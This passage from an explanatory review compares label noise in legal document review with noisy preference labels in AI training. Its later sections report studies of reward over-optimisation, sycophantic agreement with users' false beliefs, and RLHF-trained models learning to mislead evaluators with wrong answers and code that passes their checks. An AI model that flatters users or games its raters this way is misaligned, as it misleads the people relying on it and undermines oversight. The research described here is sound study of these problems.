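| Chosen at random from those the litigator had not ruled on | The assessors |

For each training set, Vinjumur built one model that used only who had written to whom, one that used only the words, and one that used both.

On the mostly disputed families, the litigator's labels gave no clear advantage in the model based on senders and recipients or in the one based on words, but they significantly raised recall in the combined model. In all three models, the assessors' labels on randomly chosen families produced significantly higher recall than their labels on disputed families. Vinjumur concludes that randomly chosen documents with non-expert labels gave the best results.

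The experiment is better evidence about which documents to train on than about who should label them. The litigator never labelled the randomly chosen training families, so nobody knows whether expert labels on those would have done even better. Disputed documents may be poor training material whoever labels them, because they are unusual. The confidence intervals are also wide because there were only 252 test families. Still, the results suggest that a team with a limited budget shouldn't train its classifier mainly on the hard cases that reviewers escalated to the SME.

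### A second opinion when reviewer and system disagree

The most detailed experiments are in Cormack and Grossman's 2017 paper, subtitled *Roger and Me*. They tested whether a fallible reviewer working with continuous active learning (CAL) could produce better final labels than the same reviewer reading every document alone.

Cormack and Grossman's CAL system ends the review automatically. The number of relevant documents found, plotted against the number read, rises steeply at first and then flattens. The system detects this bend, called the *knee*, and continues well past it before stopping. They counted each document shown before the knee as classified relevant by the system, and those shown after it as classified not relevant.

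They then compared the system's verdicts with the reviewer's. If the two agreed, the label stood. A second person decided the rest, which were of two kinds:

- documents before the knee that the reviewer had marked not relevant
- documents after the knee that the reviewer had marked relevant

This amounts to a majority vote among the reviewer, the system and the second person, who votes only to break a tie. The second person must be right on more than half of the disputed documents, but doesn't have to be better than the reviewer. The rule also takes much less work than giving all N documents a second label and settling disagreements with a third, which requires (1 + d)N extra labels, where d is the share of documents on which the first two labels differ. For 100,000 documents and 5% disagreement, that is 105,000 extra labels.

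Cormack and Grossman first tested the rule on 567,528 documents and 49 topics from TREC 4, the source of the news articles in Voorhees's study. One of the two alternative assessors acted as the reviewer and the other gave the second opinions, then they swapped roles, for 98 runs in all. Cormack and Grossman scored the runs against the official labels, which neither assessor had supplied.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents judged per topic |
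|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
| Everything the system showed | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| Documents shown that the reviewer marked relevant | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with second opinions on disagreements | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

With about 750 second opinions per topic, the combined process had higher recall and precision than a full manual review and took about 4% of the effort. The differences in recall and precision were both statistically significant.

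On average, the system showed the reviewer 94% of the relevant documents, but the reviewer marked only about six in ten of these as relevant. Most of the lost recall therefore came from the reviewer's decisions on individual documents rather than from the effect of those decisions on the ranking. On one topic, one assessor would have found 34% of the relevant documents in a full manual review, and the other would have found 59%. The system brought up relevant documents at very similar rates when each assessor trained it.

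### One archivist, three reviews

The second test used a real review, in which Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had classified 401,960 emails from the administration of former governor Tim Kaine. He first picked out emails about the Virginia Tech shooting that a legal hold required the state to preserve. He then sorted the remaining emails into archival records and non-records, and decided which archival records should be restricted.

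Cormack and Grossman trained the system on these original labels. More than two years later, Christman relabelled a sample of 2,798 emails without seeing his earlier answers, and his new labels provided the second opinions. After another two months, he reviewed the 901 emails on which his first two reviews differed, still without seeing his earlier answers, and this third review settled the correct label. The sample deliberately included many emails from small categories, so 901 out of 2,798 is not his overall rate of inconsistency. The researchers' estimates for the whole collection imply that he contradicted himself on about 1% of emails for the legal hold and about 21% for archival status.

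The overlap between Christman's first two reviews was 81% for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. The system's overlap with his second review was 80%, 62% and 56%, respectively. The system therefore matched his second review about as closely as his first review did for the legal hold and archival records, but less closely for restricted records.

| Question | Manual recall / precision | With second opinions | Emails judged: manual | Emails judged: with second opinions |
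|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | 97% / 91% | 96% / 96% | 401,960 | 40,522 |
| Archival record | 89% / 84% | 90% / 89% | 381,819 | 332,410 |
| Restricted record | 98% / 75% | 95% / 80% | 146,594 | 38,048 |

Precision rose by five percentage points on each question. The small average fall in recall was not statistically significant. The paper's discussion says that no difference exceeded 0.5%, which conflicts with its precision results.

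The saving in effort varied much more. CAL with second opinions cut the number of judgments by 90% for the legal hold but by only 13% for archival records. TAR saves the most effort when responsive documents are rare, but Christman had classed about 38% of the emails he considered for the archival question as archival, so the system had to show him a large part of the collection.

### Can the system correct its users' mistakes?

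Cormack and Grossman say that poorer feedback hardly affected the system's effectiveness and that some TAR methods reduce users' errors instead of amplifying them. They conclude that their results do not support "garbage in, garbage out".

The TREC 4 results support a limited version of this claim. Even without second opinions, precision rose from 69% to 81%, because the reviewer no longer had to read more than half a million mostly irrelevant documents, some of which they would have wrongly marked relevant. Recall stayed about the same, at 55% compared with 57%. It improved only when a second person corrected some of the reviewer's decisions. The system identified the few hundred documents on which a second opinion was most useful.

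The evidence that poor feedback barely matters is weaker. Neither experiment included a system trained on the authoritative labels, so neither shows how much better an expert-trained system would have been. People were shown nearly 23,000 documents per topic, of which 6% were relevant, and these included 94% of all the relevant documents. That is compatible with Webber and Pickens's result, since an expert-trained system might have found as many with less reading.

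The adjudication rule also fails when the system has learned the reviewer's mistake. Suppose a reviewer consistently rejects relevant spreadsheets. CAL will learn to rank spreadsheets low, and if it shows one after the knee, the reviewer will reject it again. That rejection matches the system's prediction, so nobody checks the document again. In the TREC 4 runs, the final labels still omitted about a third of the relevant documents that the system had shown. For some of these, the reviewer's wrong label had matched the system's prediction, and for the others, the second assessor had rejected the document.

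The archivist's results are less independent than those from TREC 4. Where Christman's first two reviews agreed, their shared answer counted as correct, so the experiment could not detect a mistake he made in both. His first review was also the manual method under test, and his second provided the second opinions, so each method was partly marked against its own labels. This probably helps explain why recall was so much higher than in TREC 4.

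Christman called the last round "a challenging review", which led Cormack and Grossman to suspect that many of these documents were hard to classify, not just mislabelled by accident. That differs from their earlier conclusion that most disagreement in document review is simple human error. When his earlier labels conflicted, Christman tended to choose "not relevant" in the last round. He may have been more careful by then, or he may have changed his standard after seeing so many borderline emails.

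Both experiments were simulations that used labels people had already given. Roegiest and Cormack found that reviewers are less likely to call a document relevant when they are reading the system's top-ranked documents, so a live CAL review could produce different labels.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. With CAL, a mediocre ranking can still lead to a complete set of documents if people read far enough, so some training errors result in extra reading rather than missed documents. A yes-or-no classifier's mistakes, however, end up in the result unless someone checks them.

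The kind of error matters too. Scholtes's finding that classifiers tolerate many wrong labels would make sense if correct labels on similar documents outweigh the wrong ones. Roegiest and colleagues tested people with a different idea of relevance, who mislabel similar documents in the same way. Their remedy of using several trainers works only if those trainers err in different directions.

Experiments that change who trains the classifier can also change which documents it is trained on. Vinjumur's classifiers performed best when trained on randomly chosen documents, even though non-experts had labelled them. In continuous active learning (CAL), the training documents depend on the trainer's earlier labels, and training continues throughout the review. Thousands of later labels can therefore outweigh an early mistake, which cannot happen when a classifier is trained once on a fixed batch.

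Webber and Pickens used the topic author's labels for both training and scoring, so part of the 25% may reflect the author's habits rather than relevance. In a lawsuit, much of the advantage this gives an expert trainer is legitimate, because reviewers are supposed to apply the SME's reading of the request. The exception is when the classifier has learned a mistake that the SME would correct on a second look.

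None of these experiments compared having an SME correct reviewers' shared misunderstandings with having one correct the same number of random slips. The results fit the theory that shared errors do more damage, but they do not measure how much more.

### What a cheaper trainer saves

Webber pointed out in the comments on Losey's blog that reading 25% more documents might still cost less than having an expert train the classifier. If a subject-matter expert charges $500 an hour, a contract reviewer charges $50, and each labels 50 documents an hour, then labelling 2,000 training documents costs $20,000 with the expert and $2,000 with the reviewer. The $18,000 saved would pay for contract reviewers to read 18,000 more documents at $1 each.

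If an expert-trained ranking would require the team to read 20,000 documents, the extra 5,000 cost $5,000, and using the cheaper trainer saves $13,000 overall. The two options cost the same at 72,000 documents, where the extra 18,000 cost $18,000. Beyond that point, using the SME costs less overall. A gap larger than 25%, which Roegiest and colleagues' results make plausible, would lower the break-even point, for example to 36,000 documents at 50%.

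With CAL, the expert's bill grows much faster because every document the team reads also trains the system. At the same rates, an SME would cost $160,000 to label 16,000 documents, compared with $16,000 for contract reviewers. It would be far cheaper to have reviewers train the system and the SME decide only the documents on which the reviewers and the system disagree. In the TREC 4 runs, there were about 750 such documents per topic, or $7,500 of an SME's time. The second assessor in those runs had no special authority, so an SME in that role might improve the labels more than the experiment suggests.

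Litigants now negotiate over these mixtures. Kilpatrick Townsend's *TAR 2.0… Show Me What Ya Got*, a law firm's commentary, describes a dispute over how the company Express Scripts should train its system. The plaintiffs wanted it to learn from every relevance decision. Express Scripts proposed using all reviewers' labels for most of the review but, towards the end, only those that had passed a quality check. The court allowed this, provided that the company told the plaintiffs before making the change so that they could discuss it. The plan fits Losey's belief that mistakes matter more late in training, which none of these experiments tested directly.

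The cost calculation treats all responsive documents as equally valuable, but Losey's argument about expertise is strongest when some are worth more than others. In his immigration example, the software could rank the crucial document first and a reviewer without the relevant knowledge could still reject it, and reading 25% more documents would not recover it. Under Cormack and Grossman's rule, the high rank would trigger a second opinion, but that would help only if the second person recognised what the document meant.

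## Experiments that change the labels behind AI training

Scholtes and his co-workers added known errors to the labels used to train a document classifier. AI researchers have run the same kind of experiment in more detail, reversing a chosen share of preference labels, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it gets. They have also had experts, labelling firms and other AI models label the same items, then trained a separate model on each set of labels.

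### Flipping labels at random

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong labels by treating a large reward model's choices as correct and reversing some of them. A smaller language model wrote pairs of Reddit summaries or chat replies, and the reward model picked the better one in each pair. The researchers reversed between 5% and 50% of those picks, then trained the smaller model on the result with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They measured the outcome by *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher with the large reward model than one from the untrained version.

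The win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. Below a flip rate of 30%, each extra ten percentage points of flipped labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% and made it worse only at 50%. This fits the theory of random flips, in which the number of extra labels needed to compensate also rises faster as the flip rate increases.

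Gao, Alon and Metzler cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels on one benchmark are wrong. If that is typical, the error rate in real preference data may already be close to where the curve becomes steep.

The researchers also tried making flips more likely when two answers were close in quality. Such mistakes should do less harm, but the results did not differ significantly from those with random flips at the same rate. The test may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. At low flip rates, neither kind of flip did much harm, and to reach 40% the researchers had to make the flips almost random.

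The same reward model defined the correct labels and scored the final answers. The experiment therefore measures how well training recovers that reward model's preferences, including any bias it learned from its human raters. It does not show whether people would like the results.

### Flipping labels in a pattern

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes randomly reversing the labels on a fixed share of pairs as a standard protocol. Real raters probably make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others. To imitate this, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a formula to choose which labels to reverse, based on features of each pair such as the length of the two answers, so pairs with similar features tended to have their labels reversed together.

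The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO on HH_Golden, a collection of chat replies in which the better answer is usually easy to tell. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. The win rate is how often another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the model's reply better than its reply from before this training.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy if the model copied every reversal | Measured accuracy | Win rate |
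|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

The measured accuracy stays within four points of the accuracy expected if the model had learned the reversals as a rule and applied them to new pairs. If the flips had been random, correct labels would have outnumbered wrong ones among every kind of pair, even at a 40% flip rate. The measured results support the prediction that errors that follow a pattern do more damage than the same number of random ones, although the researchers did not test random flips for comparison.

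Accuracy fell gradually, but the win rate dropped by more than 50 points once 10% of the labels were wrong. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, reversing 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing, but the win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%. A developer who checks only how well a model ranks answers could badly misjudge how well it writes them, and vice versa.

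### Wrong answer keys in mathematics and code

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace preference labels with an answer key. A program rewards the model for matching the key, even when the key is wrong. Some researchers reported that models learned almost as well from keys in which every answer was wrong as from correct keys.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked one of these keys and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. For example, some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. They removed the correct answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than when the program rewarded it only for putting its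 answer in a box.

The wrong answers in this key came from the same model before training. Because the model already tended to give them, it earned 149% more reward on average than with the correct key. A developer watching only the training reward would have concluded that the wrong key worked better.

Zhu and Kang then tested real human errors, using a dataset called BIRD that pairs ordinary questions with the database queries that answer them. One researcher reviewed 600 of these pairs and proposed corrections, a second checked the corrections, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 pairs, or 62%. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original queries than when trained on the corrected ones.

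This is unusually good evidence that careful correction improves training, because the questions were the same in both versions, the errors were ones people had actually made, and another organisation had corrected the test set. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong rewards did not reliably help. Even with it, models trained on the original queries performed 5.1% to 16.3% worse than those trained on the corrected ones.

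*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is more reassuring about smaller error rates. It replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, and most combinations of model and subject did about as well with up to 30% of answers wrong as with a clean key. At higher error rates, some tolerated 70% wrong answers while others got clearly worse at 50%. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and Kang's mathematics model lost only 1.5% when a tenth of the key was wrong. BIRD's error rate of 62% is far above the range that most models tolerate well.

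### Experts, labelling firms and AI models on the same items

*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (Kohlenberg, Horns and colleagues, 2024) compared five sources of labels on one task. Labellers read a customer's review and listed what the product could be used for, leaving out uses that had disappointed the customer. The researchers served as the experts, and the other four sources were two commercial labelling firms and two OpenAI models. Each source labelled the same 2,000 reviews, and the researchers trained an identical small language model on each set of labels.

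| Source of the labels | Trained model's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.618 |
| Experts | 0.598 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.541 |
| Labelling firm A | 0.296 |
| Labelling firm B | 0.179 |

The difference between GPT-4 and the experts was not statistically significant. The two firms did much worse, partly because they consistently found too few uses. They found at least one use in 24% and 18% of the reviews, compared with about 30% for the experts. The models trained on the firms' labels also predicted too few uses.

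GPT-4 was also far more consistent than the experts. When it labelled 100 reviews six times, its answers had an average similarity of 0.965, while six sets of expert labels averaged 0.508. This consistency may explain why its labels trained a model as well as the experts' labels did, even though the experts had written the test answers. The experts had agreed on the test answers but had divided the training reviews among seven people, so the training labels contained more of each person's quirks.

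These experts had studied the task closely but did not belong to a profession that requires years of training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a physician's or a lawyer's labels would add where a layperson cannot recognise a wrong answer. The database corrections are a closer test because they required technical skill, but they allow a comparison only of unchecked labels with checked ones, not of laypeople with experts.

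Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), a team from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, studied where a limited number of human labels helps most. In *RLTHF*, they had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on its choices. The pairs on which the reward model disagreed with GPT-4o's label were the most likely to be mislabelled, so people relabelled some of them. The team then gave the human labels extra weight, dropped doubtful pairs, trained a new reward model and repeated the process. Cormack and Grossman's rule for document review also directs people to the items on which a labeller and a trained system disagree.

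Human labels on 6% of the chat data raised the reward model's agreement with held-out human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped far less. The team then trained language models on each set of labels and had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare their answers with the starting model's.

| Labels used in training | Win rate, chat | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
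|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people relabelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people relabelling likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels did better than a full set of human labels, which *RLTHF* attributes to leaving out noisy pairs. Even if the AI judge favoured answers that reflect another AI model's taste, that can't fully explain the result, because the labels from GPT-4o alone did worst. However, the human labels in this test were probably more consistent than usual. The final reward model predicted 91.8% of them on the chat data, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

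### Finding and repairing bad labels

Buying more labels for each pair is expensive, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used extra models instead of extra raters. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data, each with the pairs in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the labelled loser's score from the labelled winner's and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models scored the labelled loser higher on average, even though they had trained on those labels.

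Many of those labels seem to be wrong. GPT-4's choice matched the human label on only 16% of the 500 test pairs with the lowest averages, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. Where the average was near zero, the two matched 54% of the time, and often neither reply was clearly better. In one such pair, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both replies just asked what kind.

The researchers next trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest averages did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training.

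Like Dawid and Skene's weighting, this method fails when most raters share a mistake, because the researcher then wrongly changes the labels of the few who got it right. Estimates of how many labels are wrong also depend heavily on the method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are wrong, not 25%.

Dropping doubtful pairs is simpler than reversing them. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality improved training when the mistakes were mostly on close calls, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with labels flipped at random, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Their filter relied on the reward model that had defined the right labels, so a developer's filter would probably work less well. In *Two Minds Better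 Than One* (2025), training the reward model on a filtered part of Anthropic's data also produced a better final model than using all of it.

Soft labels keep every pair in training but give the labelled winner a probability of, for example, 90% instead of 100%. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels helped most clearly on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the reward model quickly fitted those pairs almost perfectly by learning superficial patterns, and it ranked new pairs less well.

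Other methods change the training calculation itself. *REALM* (2026) learns how expert each rater is while it trains the language model, and gives more weight to the better ones, much as Dawid and Skene's method does when combining votes. Xu, Ye and colleagues' method, called FA-DPO, instead estimates how likely each label is to be reversed:

1. The software records features of each pair that might lead raters astray, such as the average length of the two answers and the difference between their lengths.
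2. A simple statistical model turns these features into *e*, the probability that the label is reversed. It trains first, because a neural network tends to learn general patterns before it starts memorising wrong labels.
3. The language model supplies *p*, its current probability that the labelled winner really is better. As with random flips, the probability of the recorded label is then (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).
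4. Training alternates between the two models, adjusting each to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the language model gives a label a 10% chance of being right (p = 0.1). Ordinary DPO would push the model towards that label with a weight of 1 − p, or 0.9. FA-DPO multiplies this weight by (1 − 2e)p / [(1 − 2e)p + e]. If e is 0.05, the weight falls to 0.58, and if e is 0.4, it falls to 0.04. If e is 0.9, the weight becomes −0.09, so training pushes the model slightly away from the label.

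On HH_Golden, FA-DPO kept accuracy above 98% at every flip rate, while ordinary DPO fell to 58.6%. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues designed to correct for random flips, scored 87.8% with 20% of labels reversed but only 56.8% with 40%. It assumes the same flip rate for every pair, so it cannot distinguish the kinds of pair that have reversed labels from those that don't. For an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

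A developer would probably see smaller gains than these, because the researchers created the errors from the same kind of features that FA-DPO examines. With only the natural errors in the UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO raised the billion-parameter model's accuracy by about five points but did not improve its win rate.

A small set of trusted labels can supply information that the noisy labels lack. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) left 5% of the labels in three datasets intact and added errors to the rest, making some answers more likely to be mislabelled than others. Their method estimates each answer's chance of being mislabelled by comparing the noisy labels with trusted labels on similar answers, then uses these estimates to correct the reward model's training.

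On a safety dataset, the resulting reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 65% for ordinary training on the noisy labels and 77% for the best method without trusted labels. The researchers then used these reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model, which scored 0.794 on a test of resistance to harmful requests with the correction and 0.665 without it. On one of the datasets, most of the benefit disappeared when they estimated a single error rate for all answers instead of a separate rate for each.

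In a real project, the trusted 5% could come from an expert who audits a sample, much as an SME checks first-level reviewers. Pan and colleagues used the datasets' original labels as the truth, which assumes that this expert is always right. They also did not test a reward model trained only on the trusted labels, so it is unclear how much the other 95% contributed.

### Students that outperform their teachers

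As models improve, people increasingly have to rate work they could not have produced themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem using only models. They trained a large "student" model on labels from a smaller "teacher" that had already learned the task, and the student often outperformed the teacher. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates how odd the result looks, using the example of a student model that starts out right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher model that is right 70% of the time, and ends up right 75% of the time. The paper proposes that the teacher's labels show the student what the task is, and that the student can then use knowledge from its earlier training that the teacher lacks.

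Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its teacher in simplified models. The student can learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and supply the harder ones itself. It can also improve on a teacher that has fitted random noise in its own training data, if the student's training smooths that noise away. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, similarly conclude that gains are more likely when the student learns something close to the teacher's average prediction. Both results resemble the case of the chess models that outplayed the people they learned from.

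Labels from a weak model can compete with human ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled Anthropic's preference data for a student model about ten times its size. The student's average accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 65.7% after training on the human labels. It rose to 70.0% when the student trained only on the small model's most confident 30% of labels. The accuracy measure relies on a "gold" reward model, so part of the gain could come from the small model's preferences being closer to the gold model's than the human raters' were.

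A student can also end up copying its teacher's errors. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which students learned to predict text from a teacher's outputs rather than from preference labels. A student larger than its teacher outperformed it only when the training data were limited. With much more data, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Because the student is larger, it can reproduce everything the teacher does, and with enough examples it learns to reproduce the mistakes too.

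## Experiments on models that learn to please their raters

The largest difference between legal review and AI training is that a lawyer's label never changes the document, whereas a language model changes its answers in response to ratings. If raters tend to miss some kinds of mistakes or enjoy some kinds of flattery, training makes those mistakes and that flattery more common, and the answers become harder to judge.

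### Scores that rise while quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer trains a language model too hard against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

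They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by having the model write *n* answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest ("best of n"). With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Every training label was correct by the gold model's standard, but the proxy was still an imperfect copy of that model.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

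best of n: quality gained = d(g − hd)

reinforcement learning: quality gained = d(g − h ln d)

Here *g* describes the early improvement and *h* describes how quickly it wears off. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to its starting level at d = g/h. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

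With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. This differs from the case where raters share a bias, because the extra labels here were correct.

Developers can also limit the optimisation, usually with the drift penalty in the training objective. In this experiment, the penalty did not improve answers at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training level off sooner, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping at the right moment also requires a measure of true quality, and developers have no gold model to provide one.

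*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same decline in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. A correction for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which includes the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. These experiments cannot show whether a trained model would fool people, because a gold model's judgments are not affected by fatigue or second thoughts.

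### Raters who prefer agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic's crowd workers had compared. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the workers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. Each feature had only a small effect, changing the probability that a reply was chosen by at most about six percentage points.

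For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers also compared a persuasive reply that endorsed it with a reply that corrected it. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each endorsement was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

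Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning and reduced others during best-of-n selection. Later work by Shapira and colleagues may explain such results. They found that choosing from more candidates made sycophancy more common on prompts where a reward model scored agreeing answers higher on average than corrections, and rarer on prompts where it scored corrections higher.

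Newer evidence suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who rates the answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how agreeable each answer was in three sets of human comparisons and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader's verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

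| Raters | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the less agreeable answer | Gap when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But even a weak preference can matter after training. Excluding ties, Anthropic's crowd workers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, and a rate of 60% was enough to produce a large shift in Shapira and colleagues' idealised version of training.

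Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. Chatbot Arena's users do this, and their gap on invalid moral claims was by far the largest. But Anthropic's crowd workers also wrote the messages in their chats, and their gap was small. They may not have believed what they typed, or the two groups may have discussed different things. Nobody has tested the idea directly by having both the askers and independent raters judge the same answers.

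One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the earlier example, where raters' choices gave endorsement a lead of 0.41, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the model endorsing the belief 20% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in endorsement with the least possible change to the rest of training, but they did not train a model with it. The method needs software that recognises a false belief and an endorsement of it, and a model could learn to exploit the software's mistakes.

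Using an AI judge for grading can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using rubrics that emphasised values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than with rubrics that de-emphasised those values. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

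### Sycophancy before preference training

Human ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

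These results suggest that raters are not the only cause of sycophancy, but they don't rule raters out as a cause. The three models learned from stored pairs of answers, using DPO or a similar method, so the experiment did not test long optimisation against a reward model. The example answers in instruction tuning can also come from existing models that may have learned to please raters, in which case some of the sycophancy would have come indirectly from human ratings.

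### Wrong answers that look right

A model that agrees with its users is fairly easy to recognise, but one that has become better at defending wrong answers is harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for the harder case by having people judge a model's answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

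In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct. They could see the story and the model's argument. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. Training for the reading task used two reward models. Training for the programming task rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each program, which imitated how the students checked code.

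| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' real accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall. The programming evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's code, spending slightly longer on it and writing more tests. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's failure was easy to spot.

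Part of this evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models received none of the stories. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not separate true arguments from plausible ones.

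Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on other details of the set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain on the other two rewards. Some programming problems had also lost text, but far fewer than the stories.

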